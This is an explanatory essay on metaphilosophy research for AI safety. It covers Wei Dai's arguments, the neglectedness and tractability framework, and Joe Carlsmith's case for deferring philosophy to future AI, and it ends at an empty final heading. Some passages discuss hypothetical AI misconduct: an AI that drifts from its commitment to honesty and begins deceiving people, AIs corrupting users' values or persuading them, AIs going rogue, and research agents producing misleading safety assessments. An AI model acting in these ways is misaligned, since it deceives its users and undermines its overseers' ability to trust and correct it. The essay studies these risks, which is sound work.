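# Is metaphilosophy research for AI safety neglected, and can it make progress?

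## What metaphilosophy means in AI safety, and how a research problem is judged neglected or tractable

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how people should do it. It is a small subject within academic philosophy. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, the word means something closer to a research proposal. Its main advocate is Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and digital currency.

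An AI system that acts for people on a large scale will face questions that no experiment or calculation settles, such as what to concede in a bargain with another AI, or whether AI systems have interests that count morally. In his 2019 post *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai warned that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably cause astronomical waste, and he proposed solving metaphilosophy as one way to avoid it.

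Not everyone agrees that metaphilosophy must be solved before people can trust AIs on crucial questions about the long-run future. Fin Moorhouse discussed this question with Dai in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview for the research organisation Forethought. People in the field also disagree about whether metaphilosophy research could succeed, and whether the small number of people doing it is a reason to join them.

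### Where philosophy ends and metaphilosophy begins

Dai counts a question as philosophical as long as nobody has serviceable, explicitly understood methods for answering it. Mathematicians have definition, theorem and proof. Kidney specialists examine patients, run experiments on rats and analyse tissue. People who ask which theory of rational choice is correct rely on habits of argument that nobody can fully describe. Dai says "serviceable" rather than "formal" because a field can work well long before anyone formalises its methods.

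By this test, a field stops being part of philosophy once its practitioners find dependable methods, as happened with logic and physics. Philosophy is therefore hard almost by definition, since problems that turn out to be manageable stop counting as philosophy. *Philosophical competence* is then the ability to reason well about questions for which no agreed method exists. A person or an AI system can be excellent at mathematics and have little philosophical competence.

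Someone who argues about the right theory of rational choice, using whatever half-understood methods are to hand, is doing philosophy. Metaphilosophy tries to help by understanding the methods. Dai counts several tasks under it:

- finding out whether anything unites philosophical problems besides the lack of a method;
- formalizing some part of philosophy, or finding explicit methods for some of its problems;
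- formalizing the whole, or at least stating explicitly what humans do, and what they or AIs should do, when they solve problems in general.

He concedes that the last of these may be impossible, because there may be no method that solves every problem given enough time. Researchers could still try to describe the method humans have been using, whatever its limits. When a commenter asked what "solving" metaphilosophy would mean, Dai said he imagines understanding philosophy at least as well as people now understand what it is to do mathematics or science. That is a fairly high bar, since mathematics has axiomatic set theory and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealized rule of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Dai regards both as imperfect, but he knows of nothing comparable for philosophy.

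The philosopher Timothy Williamson would dispute the contrast, since he holds that philosophy is a science and that its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences differ from one another. Dai replies by challenging others to produce a philosophical counterpart to Solomonoff induction. Whether philosophy is called a science matters less here than whether an AI gets feedback on its errors. An AI that believed two and two make five would soon fail at its tasks, but one with a mistaken moral theory might keep succeeding at everything it tried.

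### Dai's descriptions of philosophy

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* begins with the idea that philosophy is what people do with confusing questions, then describes it in several ways. One description concerns out-of-distribution cases, which are unlike those a person or an AI system learned from. Dai complained in 2019 that machine-learning systems extrapolate more or less at random in such cases, whereas people can sometimes notice that a case is strange, feel confused, and stop to think. His example is whether moral concern should extend to insects. Ordinary moral upbringing deals only with people and a few familiar animals, so a person has to reason about what their existing values imply for insects.

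One commenter thought that standard probability theory could capture the feeling of confusion. If a coin lands heads a thousand times, an observer becomes nearly certain that it always will. A single tails then spreads her beliefs across other possibilities again, which signals that she should explore before betting further. This is a plausible account of how someone notices that something is wrong, but it explains less about how she should reason next, which is what Dai wants explained.

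Philosophy also seems to Dai to be a very slow way of solving any kind of problem. People have been arguing for more than two thousand years about what makes an act right. He compares the process to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical computer that may change its earlier output. The machine has solved a problem once it stops making changes and the output is correct, but an observer can't tell whether the latest change was the last. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof settles the question, though there may be a round or two of finding and fixing flaws.

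If the method is that slow, it makes sense to use it to find faster ones, which Dai calls meta problem solving. Philosophers worked on how to do science rather than working through the questions of natural science one at a time, and scientists then answered those questions. Metaphilosophy would apply the same approach to philosophy itself.

A commenter rejected most of this picture. He thinks philosophers are good at asking questions and at separating out a manageable part of a large question for some other science to answer, but bad at answering questions themselves. The history of logic and physics fits his account about as well as it fits Dai's. They disagree about the questions that no science has yet taken over. Dai thinks people make slow progress on those, and if he is wrong, there may be no general method for metaphilosophers to find.

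### White-box and black-box routes

Dai had set out the practical options six years earlier, in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). "Friendly AI" was then the usual term for an AI whose goals would be good for humanity. Dai argued that the builders of an AI powerful enough to shape the whole future would face open problems in ethics, the philosophy of mind, decision theory and epistemology. They could try to solve all of these beforehand and code in the answers, but that would be difficult and would require them to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might meet.

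On the *black-box route*, the AI draws on human philosophers, and its builders never understand what those philosophers are doing. Dai objected in 2013 that people find it hard to test or debug what they do not understand. In some designs of this type, the AI would also need superhuman power before it could produce any philosophical answers, so nobody could check the answers safely in advance. One commenter replied that people could test a black box made of emulated human brains in ordinary ways once brain emulation was possible. Dai doubted that brain emulation would arrive before other kinds of advanced AI.

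By 2019 Dai was considering a version closer to current practice, in which a machine-learning system imitates the observable behaviour of philosophers. He divided philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to past arguments. He thought a system could probably learn to evaluate, but that there was too little training data for proposing ideas and that the gradual changes in a philosopher's outlook are hidden from view. He granted that it could work to train only the evaluator and then search for the arguments it rates highest, but saw no reason to be confident that it would. His point about scarce data is probably weaker now, since he made it before language models could write a passable philosophical essay, but his point about hidden changes of outlook does not depend on how much text there is.

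The *white-box route* is to understand philosophy well enough to program it into the AI as an algorithm. Dai thought this might be the most promising route. He saw no strong evidence that the task is beyond human ability, since few people had tried, but he also saw no progress and no clear hint of how to proceed. Designers could also combine approaches, using a partial understanding of philosophical method to guide what an AI learns from philosophers.

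Philosophers have one well-known partial description of their method, *reflective equilibrium*. It is the state a person reaches by adjusting judgements about cases and general principles until they fit together. Suppose a cook believes that causing pain needs a good reason, whoever feels it, and that boiling lobsters alive for a slightly better dinner is fine. Then she comes to think that lobsters feel pain. She can drop the judgement about lobsters or narrow the principle so that it covers only some creatures. If she narrows it, she has to check what it now implies for octopuses and newborn babies. She keeps adjusting until nothing conflicts. The description does not specify whether to change the judgement or the principle, and a second cook with the same starting beliefs might reach a different conclusion. A programmer would need much more detail, which is why some researchers have built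 formal models of the process.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the idea central to what he wants from AI. His "human-like philosophy" is the kind of reflective equilibrium that humans would endorse on reflection, and he allows that this may be a contingent fact about humans and not an objective truth. Dai writes of reasoning in a "principled or correct way", which allows for right answers that humans would miss. This difference matters for the black-box route. Records of how philosophers reason are direct evidence about what humans would endorse, but if the target is truth, they show only what some people have believed.

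### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Dai's verdict on the white-box route runs together the fact that few people have tried and the suspicion that the problem is very hard. Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and labour do the most good, have a framework for pulling these apart. According to *ITN framework*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014. The careers-advice organisation behind 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* made that form widely known. Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, writes it as three ratios, here with researchers as the resource:

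- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in effort
- Neglectedness = % increase in effort ÷ extra researcher

In the product, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in effort" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. This leaves the good done per extra researcher, which is what someone choosing a field wants to know.

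In a hypothetical example, one field has five researchers, another has 500, and solving either field's problem would do equal good. One more researcher raises effort by 20% in the small field and by 0.2% in the large one. In the large field, each 1% of extra effort solves 0.1% of the problem.

| | Field of 5 | Field of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort added by one researcher | 20% | 0.2% |
| Share of the problem she solves, at equal tractability | 2% | 0.02% |
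| Share she solves if the small field is 100 times less tractable | 0.02% | 0.02% |

So the small field is the better choice unless its tractability is more than 100 times lower. (The ratios are exact only for small changes, and 20% is not very small. With logarithmic returns the break-even figure is about 91.)

The formula is true by definition when multiplied out, but the advice to prefer neglected problems also assumes diminishing returns. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, show this with two cases. Let *W* be the work already done and *X* the progress made. If *X* = *a* log *W*, every doubling of effort solves the same share of the problem, so going from five researchers to ten achieves as much as going from 500 to 1,000. Tractability is then the constant *a*, and an extra unit of work yields *a*/*W*, which shrinks as the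 field grows. If instead *X* = *W*, an extra unit of work yields the same amount however much has already been done. Tractability as the formula defines it is then 100 times higher in the field of 500 than in the field of five, which exactly offsets the smaller field's advantage in neglectedness. Kwa illustrates the linear case with a heap of rubbish in a backyard, where each load takes about the same effort to haul away.

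80,000 Hours thinks that returns usually diminish because people take the best opportunities first, and that they most likely do so logarithmically. The 2017 essay *Against neglectedness* objects that the organisation gives neglectedness too much weight. The logarithmic pattern also has clear exceptions. A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that nobody had spent anything on a COVID-19 vaccine when the disease appeared, yet raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. A young research field could have a similar threshold if a handful of isolated people cannot criticize and build on one another's work.

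Kwa thinks a hundredfold gap in tractability is unusual. His baseline is a problem with a 10% chance of being solved if effort doubles. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or roughly a thousand times the effort, to reach the same 10%, and he thinks most solvable problems do better than that. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved by a single doubling. He concludes that most problems are within a factor of 100 of each other in tractability, which is the gap that the small field's size can offset in the example. 80,000 Hours uses a wider scale, on which doubling the effort may solve anything from 0.01% of a problem to all of it.

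Kwa also lists exceptions, including problems for which nobody has a plan of attack. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on teleportation or time travel because "we do not have an attack". This exception could well apply to metaphilosophy, given Dai's own remark about the lack of clear hints. Another commenter argued that extreme neglect is itself a warning, since people may have looked at the problem and decided not to work on it. Similarly, 80,000 Hours notes that few institutes study ageing, partly because many scientists believe it is very hard to stop. It advises that neglectedness counts in a problem's favour only when others neglect it for bad reasons. But it adds that a problem nobody has worked on could easily turn out to be more solvable than people think, and that finding this out is valuable in itself.

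The arithmetic also depends on how broadly the field is defined. *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (2025), a post about back-of-the-envelope calculations with the three factors, recommends them for narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes, and urges caution with broad or speculative ones. A common error is to define a problem broadly when estimating its importance and narrowly when counting the people working on it. This is easy to do with metaphilosophy, where someone might include the value of every philosophical question that AI systems will ever answer correctly, but count only the people who say they work on metaphilosophy for AI. Academic philosophers who study philosophical method, logicians and decision theorists also contribute something to that larger goal. If counting them turned a field of five into a field of 500, the hundredfold advantage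 would be gone. With the narrow count, the estimate of importance should include only what the five people's kind of work could achieve.

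## The case that the work is urgent

*Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) describes how Wei Dai reached metaphilosophy by asking where each subject that interested him came from. He liked science at ten and discovered the philosophy of science at 15. By 20 he thought probability theory solved its problems elegantly, though puzzles remained about how to reason if one might be copied or lose one's memory. At 25 he moved on to decision theory, the study of rational choice, because von Neumann and Morgenstern, as he read them, had derived probability from it. Decision theory seemed to come from philosophers trying to do philosophy, and at about 35 he began asking what that involved. By then he also had a practical reason to ask, since the AIs that people build might need to be good at philosophy.

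Dai estimates that each step left behind 90% to 99% of the people who had come that far. Taken literally, this means that out of a million children who like science, at most a hundred would still be with him after four steps. He finds this puzzling because he thinks anyone who keeps asking such questions about a serious problem will end up at metaphilosophy. But the people who stopped may have had good reasons. One commenter went through similar steps, then turned back after deciding that most of the higher levels were confused abstraction.

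The argument for urgency doesn't depend on this history. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai says that a good long-term future appears to require right answers to many philosophical questions that people find hard. Together with his later writing, this gives a case with four premises:

1. Advanced AI will bring new philosophical questions, and some wrong answers to them would do enormous or permanent harm.
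2. AI may create such questions faster than it solves them, even if it is aligned, meaning that it tries to do what the people it works for want.
3. People cannot reliably check the answers that AI gives them.
4. Nobody knows a method of reasoning that would make the answers trustworthy.

If all four are true, advanced AI is riskier than even many people who already worry about it think. Dai thinks researchers should say so publicly, even if they don't know how to solve metaphilosophy. When he wrote the 2023 post, he had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find, and nobody had brought it up. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he asks why others don't argue, as he does, that philosophical difficulty makes alignment harder and is one more reason to stop AI development.

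### Questions that AI creates

Some of the new questions concern bargaining. If two AIs negotiate over resources, each may gain by committing to a demand first, and an AI with the wrong theory of when to commit could concede far too much. Others concern the AIs themselves. People might wrong an AI by creating it, or owe it something afterwards, and a powerful system might run computations in which something suffers. Dai also worries that technology will let people make their values permanent, and that many will do so to prove their loyalty to a religion or an ideology.

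AI systems will also give advice on economic policy, and people can't check that perfectly either. Dai answers that a society can probably recover from a bad economic policy but may not recover from a permanent choice of values, because the people who would need to change their minds have made sure that they won't.

Dai worries that AI will be much better at creating philosophical problems than at solving them, for two reasons. First, the most obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning is to train a system on what philosophers do, which he considers risky. Second, developers may spend far more on technical ability than on philosophical ability, because customers pay for technical ability.

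Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who reviewed the 2019 post for a newsletter, was not convinced. Technology already advances faster than philosophy, so he wanted to know whether AI would widen the gap faster than it would grow otherwise. He thought AI might have more room to improve on humans in philosophy than in engineering, because humans are only just capable of philosophical progress and other animals aren't capable of it at all. He described these intuitions as fragile and probably wrong. Dai doesn't regard his specific arguments that AIs will be bad at philosophy as very strong either. He mostly thinks that people should worry until they have a good reason not to. That is a sensible attitude to irreversible mistakes, but it gives no estimate of how likely the second premise is to be true.

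Fin Moorhouse took up the same question when he interviewed Dai in June 2026. According to Forethought's summary, they discussed whether the philosophical and strategic competence of the leading AIs will inevitably lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. They also discussed AI superpersuasion, how status games distort morally important decisions, and whether a good future requires people to converge on philosophical views or only to design good institutions.

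### Answers that people cannot check

If an AI argues that a certain kind of digital mind cannot suffer, its user cannot test the claim the way an engineer can test a bridge by loading it until it bends. She could ask philosophers, but they disagree about consciousness. Dai points out that people already face serious philosophical questions about nuclear weapons and farmed animals, and that nobody has settled them by asking smart, honest humans. He also expects developers to make AIs persuasive, which will expose people to bad but convincing arguments.

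Wei Dai says in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running thread of brief posts, that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. He thinks this could take decades, which is one of his reasons for wanting a long pause in AI development. A good enough account of philosophical reasoning might allow an AI to separate good arguments from merely persuasive ones. His main technical alternative is a design in which an AI uses idealized versions of humans to repair its user's values after something has corrupted them.

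Elsewhere Dai asks much more of metaphilosophy: an account of how to reflect on values that is so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it. But an account of good argument could help an AI long before every religious and political group accepted the account. And universal agreement may not be necessary if institutions can keep people who disagree from ruining one another's future.

Dai also treats the small number of competent professional philosophers as a sign that civilization isn't ready for advanced AI. He compares an AI company with no philosophers to a company trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The only philosopher he knew of at an AI company was Amanda Askell, though Joe Carlsmith has also joined one, Anthropic. The comparison probably overstates what philosophers could contribute, because by Dai's own definition they lack the kind of dependable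 methods that physicists have for studying a plasma. A company that hired fifty philosophers would get people practised at noticing bad arguments, but it would still lack a way to tell when those philosophers were right.

### How much philosophy a good future needs

Dai at first saw only the three routes he had described in 2013: solving the problems beforehand, programming in an understood method, or having the AI learn from humans. By 2019 other people had suggested two more, which made him slightly more optimistic. Humanity might stop technological progress after building AI but before colonizing space, then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy. Or people might build *corrigible* AIs, which accept correction from their users. For this to work, enough users would have to care about getting philosophy right, and their AIs would have to protect them and obtain a fair share of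 the universe for them while they worked on it. Dai thinks competition between developers, failures to coordinate and the weaknesses of human judgement make it hard to follow any of the five routes without something going wrong.

A commenter called Shmi thought that such a list mostly reveals the limits of its author's imagination. Dai replied that if people have looked for a solution for some time and every plausible approach seems hard, that is useful evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi accepted this as an indicator but pointed to quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. It became the most precise theory in physics although its mathematics is still inconsistent, and Soviet physicists had rejected the whole approach for years because of one such difficulty. Shmi suspected that AI alignment could also make adequate progress without resolving all its philosophical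 problems. The example offers limited encouragement, because physicists could trust an inconsistent theory once its predictions matched their measurements.

William_S, another commenter, suggested that a pretty good future might need much less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai agreed that there is a significant chance of getting lucky. He thinks, for example, that human decisions might be able to influence universes far larger than this one, but if they can't, people lose nothing by never working out how. But he doesn't think anyone trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe should count on such luck. William_S ended up accepting the argument as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, which is enough for Dai's purpose, though not as proof that the future will go badly without great philosophical progress.

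Shah was most optimistic about corrigible AI, which he thought might "just work". Dai objected that AIs could corrupt their users' values, either by accident or because someone directs them to. In a fast-changing world, a corrigible AI would have to keep asking its user what she wants, and the questions might change her values. Shah answered that the AI could first help her develop a theory of how values become corrupted, and put off the dangerous questions until then. Dai thought that if people had made little progress on metaphilosophy by the time human-level AI arrived, the AI probably wouldn't be much help with it.

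Shah objected that if AI can't help because metaphilosophy is too hard, that is no reason for people to work on it now, and he saw no reason why AI should fail merely because people hadn't started earlier. Dai's better answer is that any corruption that happens before a remedy is in place will probably never be reversed. So early work has a clear advantage if AIs start to distort people's values early on, but much less of one otherwise. Shah still agreed that almost nobody was working on the problem and that it could use more thought.

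### Legible and illegible problems

In November 2025 Dai added an argument about which safety problems researchers should work on. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and so are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow others to, until the problem is solved. If they find a problem obscure or have a blind spot for it, the problem is *illegible*, and they may well go ahead with deployment despite it.

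Suppose a company's new system has two open problems. At the present pace, researchers will solve the legible one in three years and the illegible one in eight. The company waits only for the legible problem to be solved, so it launches in year three, five years before the illegible one is solved. If extra researchers solve the legible problem in two years, the company launches six years too early. If instead somebody gets the company's leaders to understand the illegible problem, the company waits until year eight. Dai therefore thinks that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for preventing existential catastrophe, much like work that makes AI more capable. Dai also thinks that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it.

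He says the idea came to him when he woke up, and that it explained why he had felt bad when he heard that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had repeatedly said that he wanted more philosophers to do that, but he realized that he really wanted them to work on the illegible problems, and above all to make those problems more legible.

One commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai replied that the common argument against making AI more capable has the same form. The commenter saw a difference, since someone who makes AI more capable is directly building something dangerous. Dai answered that a more capable AI does harm only if someone deploys it too soon or fails to secure it.

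A more damaging objection is that leaders may deploy an AI even when they understand the danger. One commenter called the belief that they would hold off "the halt assumption". He pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after the MechaHitler incident, in which xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Hitler. Another commenter said that people under the right incentives can be amazingly good at not noticing obvious problems. If the company in the example will launch in year two whatever happens, extra work on the legible problem removes one of the two dangers in time and doesn't bring the launch forward. Explaining the illegible problem to the leaders doesn't delay the launch either. The objection therefore weakens both Dai's case against legible work and his case for raising the alarm, but it barely affects the case for solving illegible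 problems directly.

Legibility also comes in degrees, as Dai says in the post, though he treats it as binary for simplicity. A commenter noted that this affects the advice, since trying to solve a half-understood problem is often a good way to help others understand it. In the footnotes, Dai credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with the related point that a less legible problem may have more legible ones as prerequisites. For example, researchers may need to learn how to align present models before they can align much stronger ones. Dai would respond by asking whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to aim for. When someone suggested that a person could also join Anthropic and make the illegible problems legible to its employees, Dai called it a good point and said he hoped Carlsmith would do so.

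The commenter who questioned the halt assumption also asked for examples, and Dai gave a long list in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It includes the risks that AI will give people enough power to corrupt them and that human values will fail in circumstances unlike those that formed them. Dai admits he feels somewhat hopeless about making all of these problems clear to the people who matter. Future AI advisers might understand the problems better, but only if they are good at philosophy, and he considers AI philosophical competence itself still largely illegible.

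He ends with a different idea, from a discussion with a commenter, Will Petillo. It may be more effective to persuade leaders that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see. This would take one argument instead of a dozen, though a leader who accepted it would still not know when it was safe to go ahead.

### Whether the work could do harm

Dai also studies metaphilosophy because he has thought since about 2012 that it is less likely to make things worse than any other AI-related work he could do. He said this in 2023 in reply to a commenter who considered extinction the more pressing danger. From a selfish point of view, Dai wrote, he was a bit more scared of surviving into a dystopia run by AI that is aligned only in a narrow technical sense. He added that people have done so much harm in the name of good that "first do no harm" deserves to be taken much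 more seriously.

His later argument about legibility gives this claim some support. If company leaders aren't waiting for anyone to solve metaphilosophy, progress on it won't lead them to launch sooner. But Dai notes that work on a problem can become harmful once that problem is legible while others remain hidden. By that reasoning, research on metaphilosophy would become less safe if his campaign to draw attention to it succeeded.

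The research might also make AI more capable in general. A commenter on the list of problems was interested in making AIs better at philosophy relative to their other abilities, but doubted that it could be done. Philosophy requires reasoning precisely, noticing confusion and turning it into useful questions, and an AI that got better at those would get better at many other things. This is more of a worry for people who train models than for someone who, like Dai, works mainly on theory.

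Dai has described another way such work can backfire. He fears that a movement to solve such problems will attract people whose income and status come to depend on having good solutions, and that these people will make it harder to build agreement on a pause. He thinks the movement should say from the start that the problems may not be solvable in time without a pause.

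## The case for leaving philosophy to future AI systems

Rohin Shah's hope that AI will help with metaphilosophy is a form of *deferral*, which means leaving philosophical questions to later AI systems, or to people working with their help. Someone who favours deferral can agree with Wei Dai that philosophy is very hard. They need only believe that AI systems will become better at it than people are now, and that people can avoid irreversible mistakes in the meantime.

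Carlsmith made a careful case of this kind in his January 2026 essay on human-like philosophy. He works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but he was speaking only for himself. He wants people to work on AI philosophy now, mostly by training and testing AI systems, and he thinks they can make progress on this without first finding a general method for answering philosophical questions.

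### Extending concepts to unfamiliar cases

Carlsmith begins with an ordinary example of philosophical work, in which a philosopher proposes that knowledge is justified true belief and then tests the definition on odd cases. In one case, a woman glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief about the time is true and she has a good reason for it, but most people hesitate to say that she knows it. The philosopher has to revise the definition or overrule the intuition.

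Carlsmith compares applying a concept to unfamiliar cases with out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning. The familiar uses of the concept are like training data, and philosophy helps people decide how it applies beyond them. AI systems will face many such cases. A company can train a model to be honest in ordinary conversations, but the model may later have to work out what honesty requires in a negotiation among thousands of AIs that no person can follow. It can't always ask a human, because there may be no time or because how it words the question would determine the answer.

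He also doubts that every such question has a correct answer. People who agree on most of morality may extend it differently when they think about medical experiments on pigs. They may still want an AI to extend their concepts as they would, even if they can't say exactly how. So he thinks teaching philosophy to an AI may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching mathematics.

Humans don't all reason in the same way. Carlsmith treats the choice among their ways of reasoning as part of the wider question of whom an AI should serve, which he leaves open. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai argues that philosophers disagree so much, even within one tradition, that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Dai finds none of the developers' options attractive: they could impose their own tradition on everybody, or build AIs that reproduce the whole range of human philosophies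 or some compromise. A company that trains one model for users around the world will soon have to choose.

### What Carlsmith thinks can wait

Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably requires right answers about consciousness, moral status and decision theory. But he denies that people need to solve these problems now, or to "meta-solve" them, which would mean being confident about what a solution looks like or what procedure would lead to one. People have always had to choose their next few steps without knowing the whole path, and he doesn't think advanced AI changes this. He disagrees directly with Dai, whose metaphilosophy is largely a search for a procedure that would lead to solutions.

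Carlsmith thinks some writers set the standard too high because they imagine handing the universe to an AI that will optimize it without limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that people couldn't even build an AI that maximized paperclips as they intended, because it would end up making things that it counts as paperclips but people don't. Carlsmith wants developers to aim for AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue. Such an AI's concepts only have to withstand the pressure it will put on them. An AI that merely tries not to lie puts less pressure on the concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Nobody needs sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its aims.

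He adds that most philosophical errors aren't permanent. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a fetus is a person. Some of these errors do great harm, but they threaten the whole future only if they commit people permanently to a wrong course. Borderline cases may also matter less because they are borderline. Someone who values life needn't care much whether a self-copying pattern in a simple computer simulation is alive, since it lacks most of what she values in living things. This is less reassuring about digital minds, because it may be unclear whether a program can suffer, but if it can, its suffering could matter as much as anyone's.

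Carlsmith makes exceptions for manipulation, which he doesn't think can wait, and for decisions that may be hard to reverse, such as early rules for colonizing space.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, puts the cost of error far higher. The name is the pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, a blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He believes that civilization will lose nearly all the value it could have unless it answers several very hard ethical questions correctly. His example comes from population ethics. *Totalism* judges a population by its total welfare. A *critical-level theory* counts an extra happy life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Here is an invented case in which the threshold is 5 and the same resources could support either of two populations:

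| | Ten lives at welfare 10 | 10,000 lives at welfare 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism (number × welfare) | 100 | 10,000 |
| Critical-level theory (number × (welfare − 5)) | 50 | −40,000 |

By totalist standards, the small population has 1% of the value of the large one, while critical-level views imply that the large population is a disaster. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that a world guided by no moral theory would have less than 10% of the compromise world's value, which is less than 1% of the best world's.

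Both writers could be right. A mistake about population ethics does little damage this year, but the damage may be almost total if people still believe it when they decide how to use distant galaxies. Deferral therefore depends on keeping such decisions open until philosophy improves.

### Capability and disposition

Carlsmith divides the task of building AIs that do human-like philosophy into two parts. *Capability* means that an AI is good at such philosophy, and *disposition* means that it actually reasons that way.

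Carlsmith expects AI to become capable at philosophy by default, eventually. An AI that is better than humans at everything is also better at philosophy, and a superintelligence would know far more than humans do about how people reason. This is nearly true by definition, so it doesn't show that philosophical ability will arrive as early as ability in coding or chemistry. He allows that the timing may matter, because developers will want early AIs to help with safety research, and making them good enough at philosophy may take special data and a lot of tedious work.

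Dai's comment is about this gap. He thinks it will be too late to stop if AIs surpass people in most fields while their philosophy lags behind or is distorted. He later noticed one narrow way to avoid this, which is for the AIs themselves to realize they are bad at philosophy and understand what this implies for strategy. He expects AIs to lack that insight by default too, although developers may find it somewhat easier to supply than competence in philosophy.

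Today's systems give Carlsmith's expectation some support. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog judges them to be worse at philosophy than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates, though this is only his impression. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research, even though journals already receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a working prototype, Pensatura, which he and Caleb Ontiveros hope will deliver philosophical judgement quickly enough to inform important decisions. For now it handles only philosophical questions about AI research. If a system like this succeeds, it will show that AI can do good philosophy, but it will be weaker evidence that AI develops this ability by default, because the system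 was built specifically for philosophy.

Philosophers may also disagree about whether an AI has become good at philosophy. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reported on a three-year study by Yibo Meng and colleagues of 16 philosophy scholars. As the participants came to recognize the formal competence of generative AI, they drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have been changing their standards to exclude AI, or they may have learned what formal competence leaves out, and a study of 16 people isn't enough to tell which.

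Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty is an AI's disposition. An AI could predict how thoughtful humans would settle a case and then settle it differently, much as an atheist can explain what a theologian would say. It might start out committed to honesty, decide on reflection that other things outweigh honesty, and begin to deceive people. Teaching it more about human reasoning wouldn't help, because it can already predict what humans would say.

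He replies that developers face much the same difficulty with all *conceptual research*, meaning research that people can't easily check by experiment or formal proof. They will have to learn how to get an AI to do such research as well as it can, whether or not the subject is philosophy. He admits that philosophy may be harder than the rest. Intelligent aliens would plausibly arrive at similar ways of judging whether a new technology is safe, so an AI might pick those up from its other training, but the aliens might well not arrive at human ethics. Feedback is also scarcer in philosophy. A forecaster who can't wait until 2040 can still test her methods on older or shorter-range forecasts. Nobody can test an ethical theory like that, because no result ever comes in, and even if philosophers come to agree on a theory, they could all be wrong.

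### Safe AIs first

Carlsmith therefore suggests that developers first build AIs that don't go rogue, and use them for tasks that don't require very human-like concepts. An AI whose idea of honesty differs slightly from the human one (he calls it "schmonesty") could still behave honestly in every case that matters at that stage. People would then use those AIs to work out how to handle the more delicate questions. The AIs might help design successors that reason in a more human way, help scientists emulate human brains (which would bring back the black-box route), or find ways for ordinary human judgement to play the central part.

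The plan resembles Carlsmith's advice for alignment research in general. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he was most optimistic about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He thought AIs could do a huge amount of this research, and that the results would help people automate conceptual research safely. In the 2026 essay, he makes the more controversial claim that AIs without very human-like motivations could also do a lot of the conceptual research. His example is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to build or use.

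*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a reason to doubt this. It argues that AI research agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if none of them deliberately sabotages the work. Alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. If the paper is right, people may believe they have built safe AIs when they haven't, and then trust the same AIs with philosophy, where mistakes are even harder to detect. Carlsmith answers that automated experiments could also teach people a great deal about how to evaluate conceptual research. That would help only if people learned it before they relied on the assessments.

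A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* argued that research on making AI more powerful may be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. Developers who are making AI more powerful can ultimately measure their progress by revenue, or by the production of chips and electricity, and they can try again after a failure. To check whether an AI is aligned, they have only fallible human judgement. If the commenter is right, the AIs from the first stage of Carlsmith's plan would speed up the arrival of stronger systems more than they speed up philosophy, and people would have less time for the second stage.

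### Three reasons for optimism

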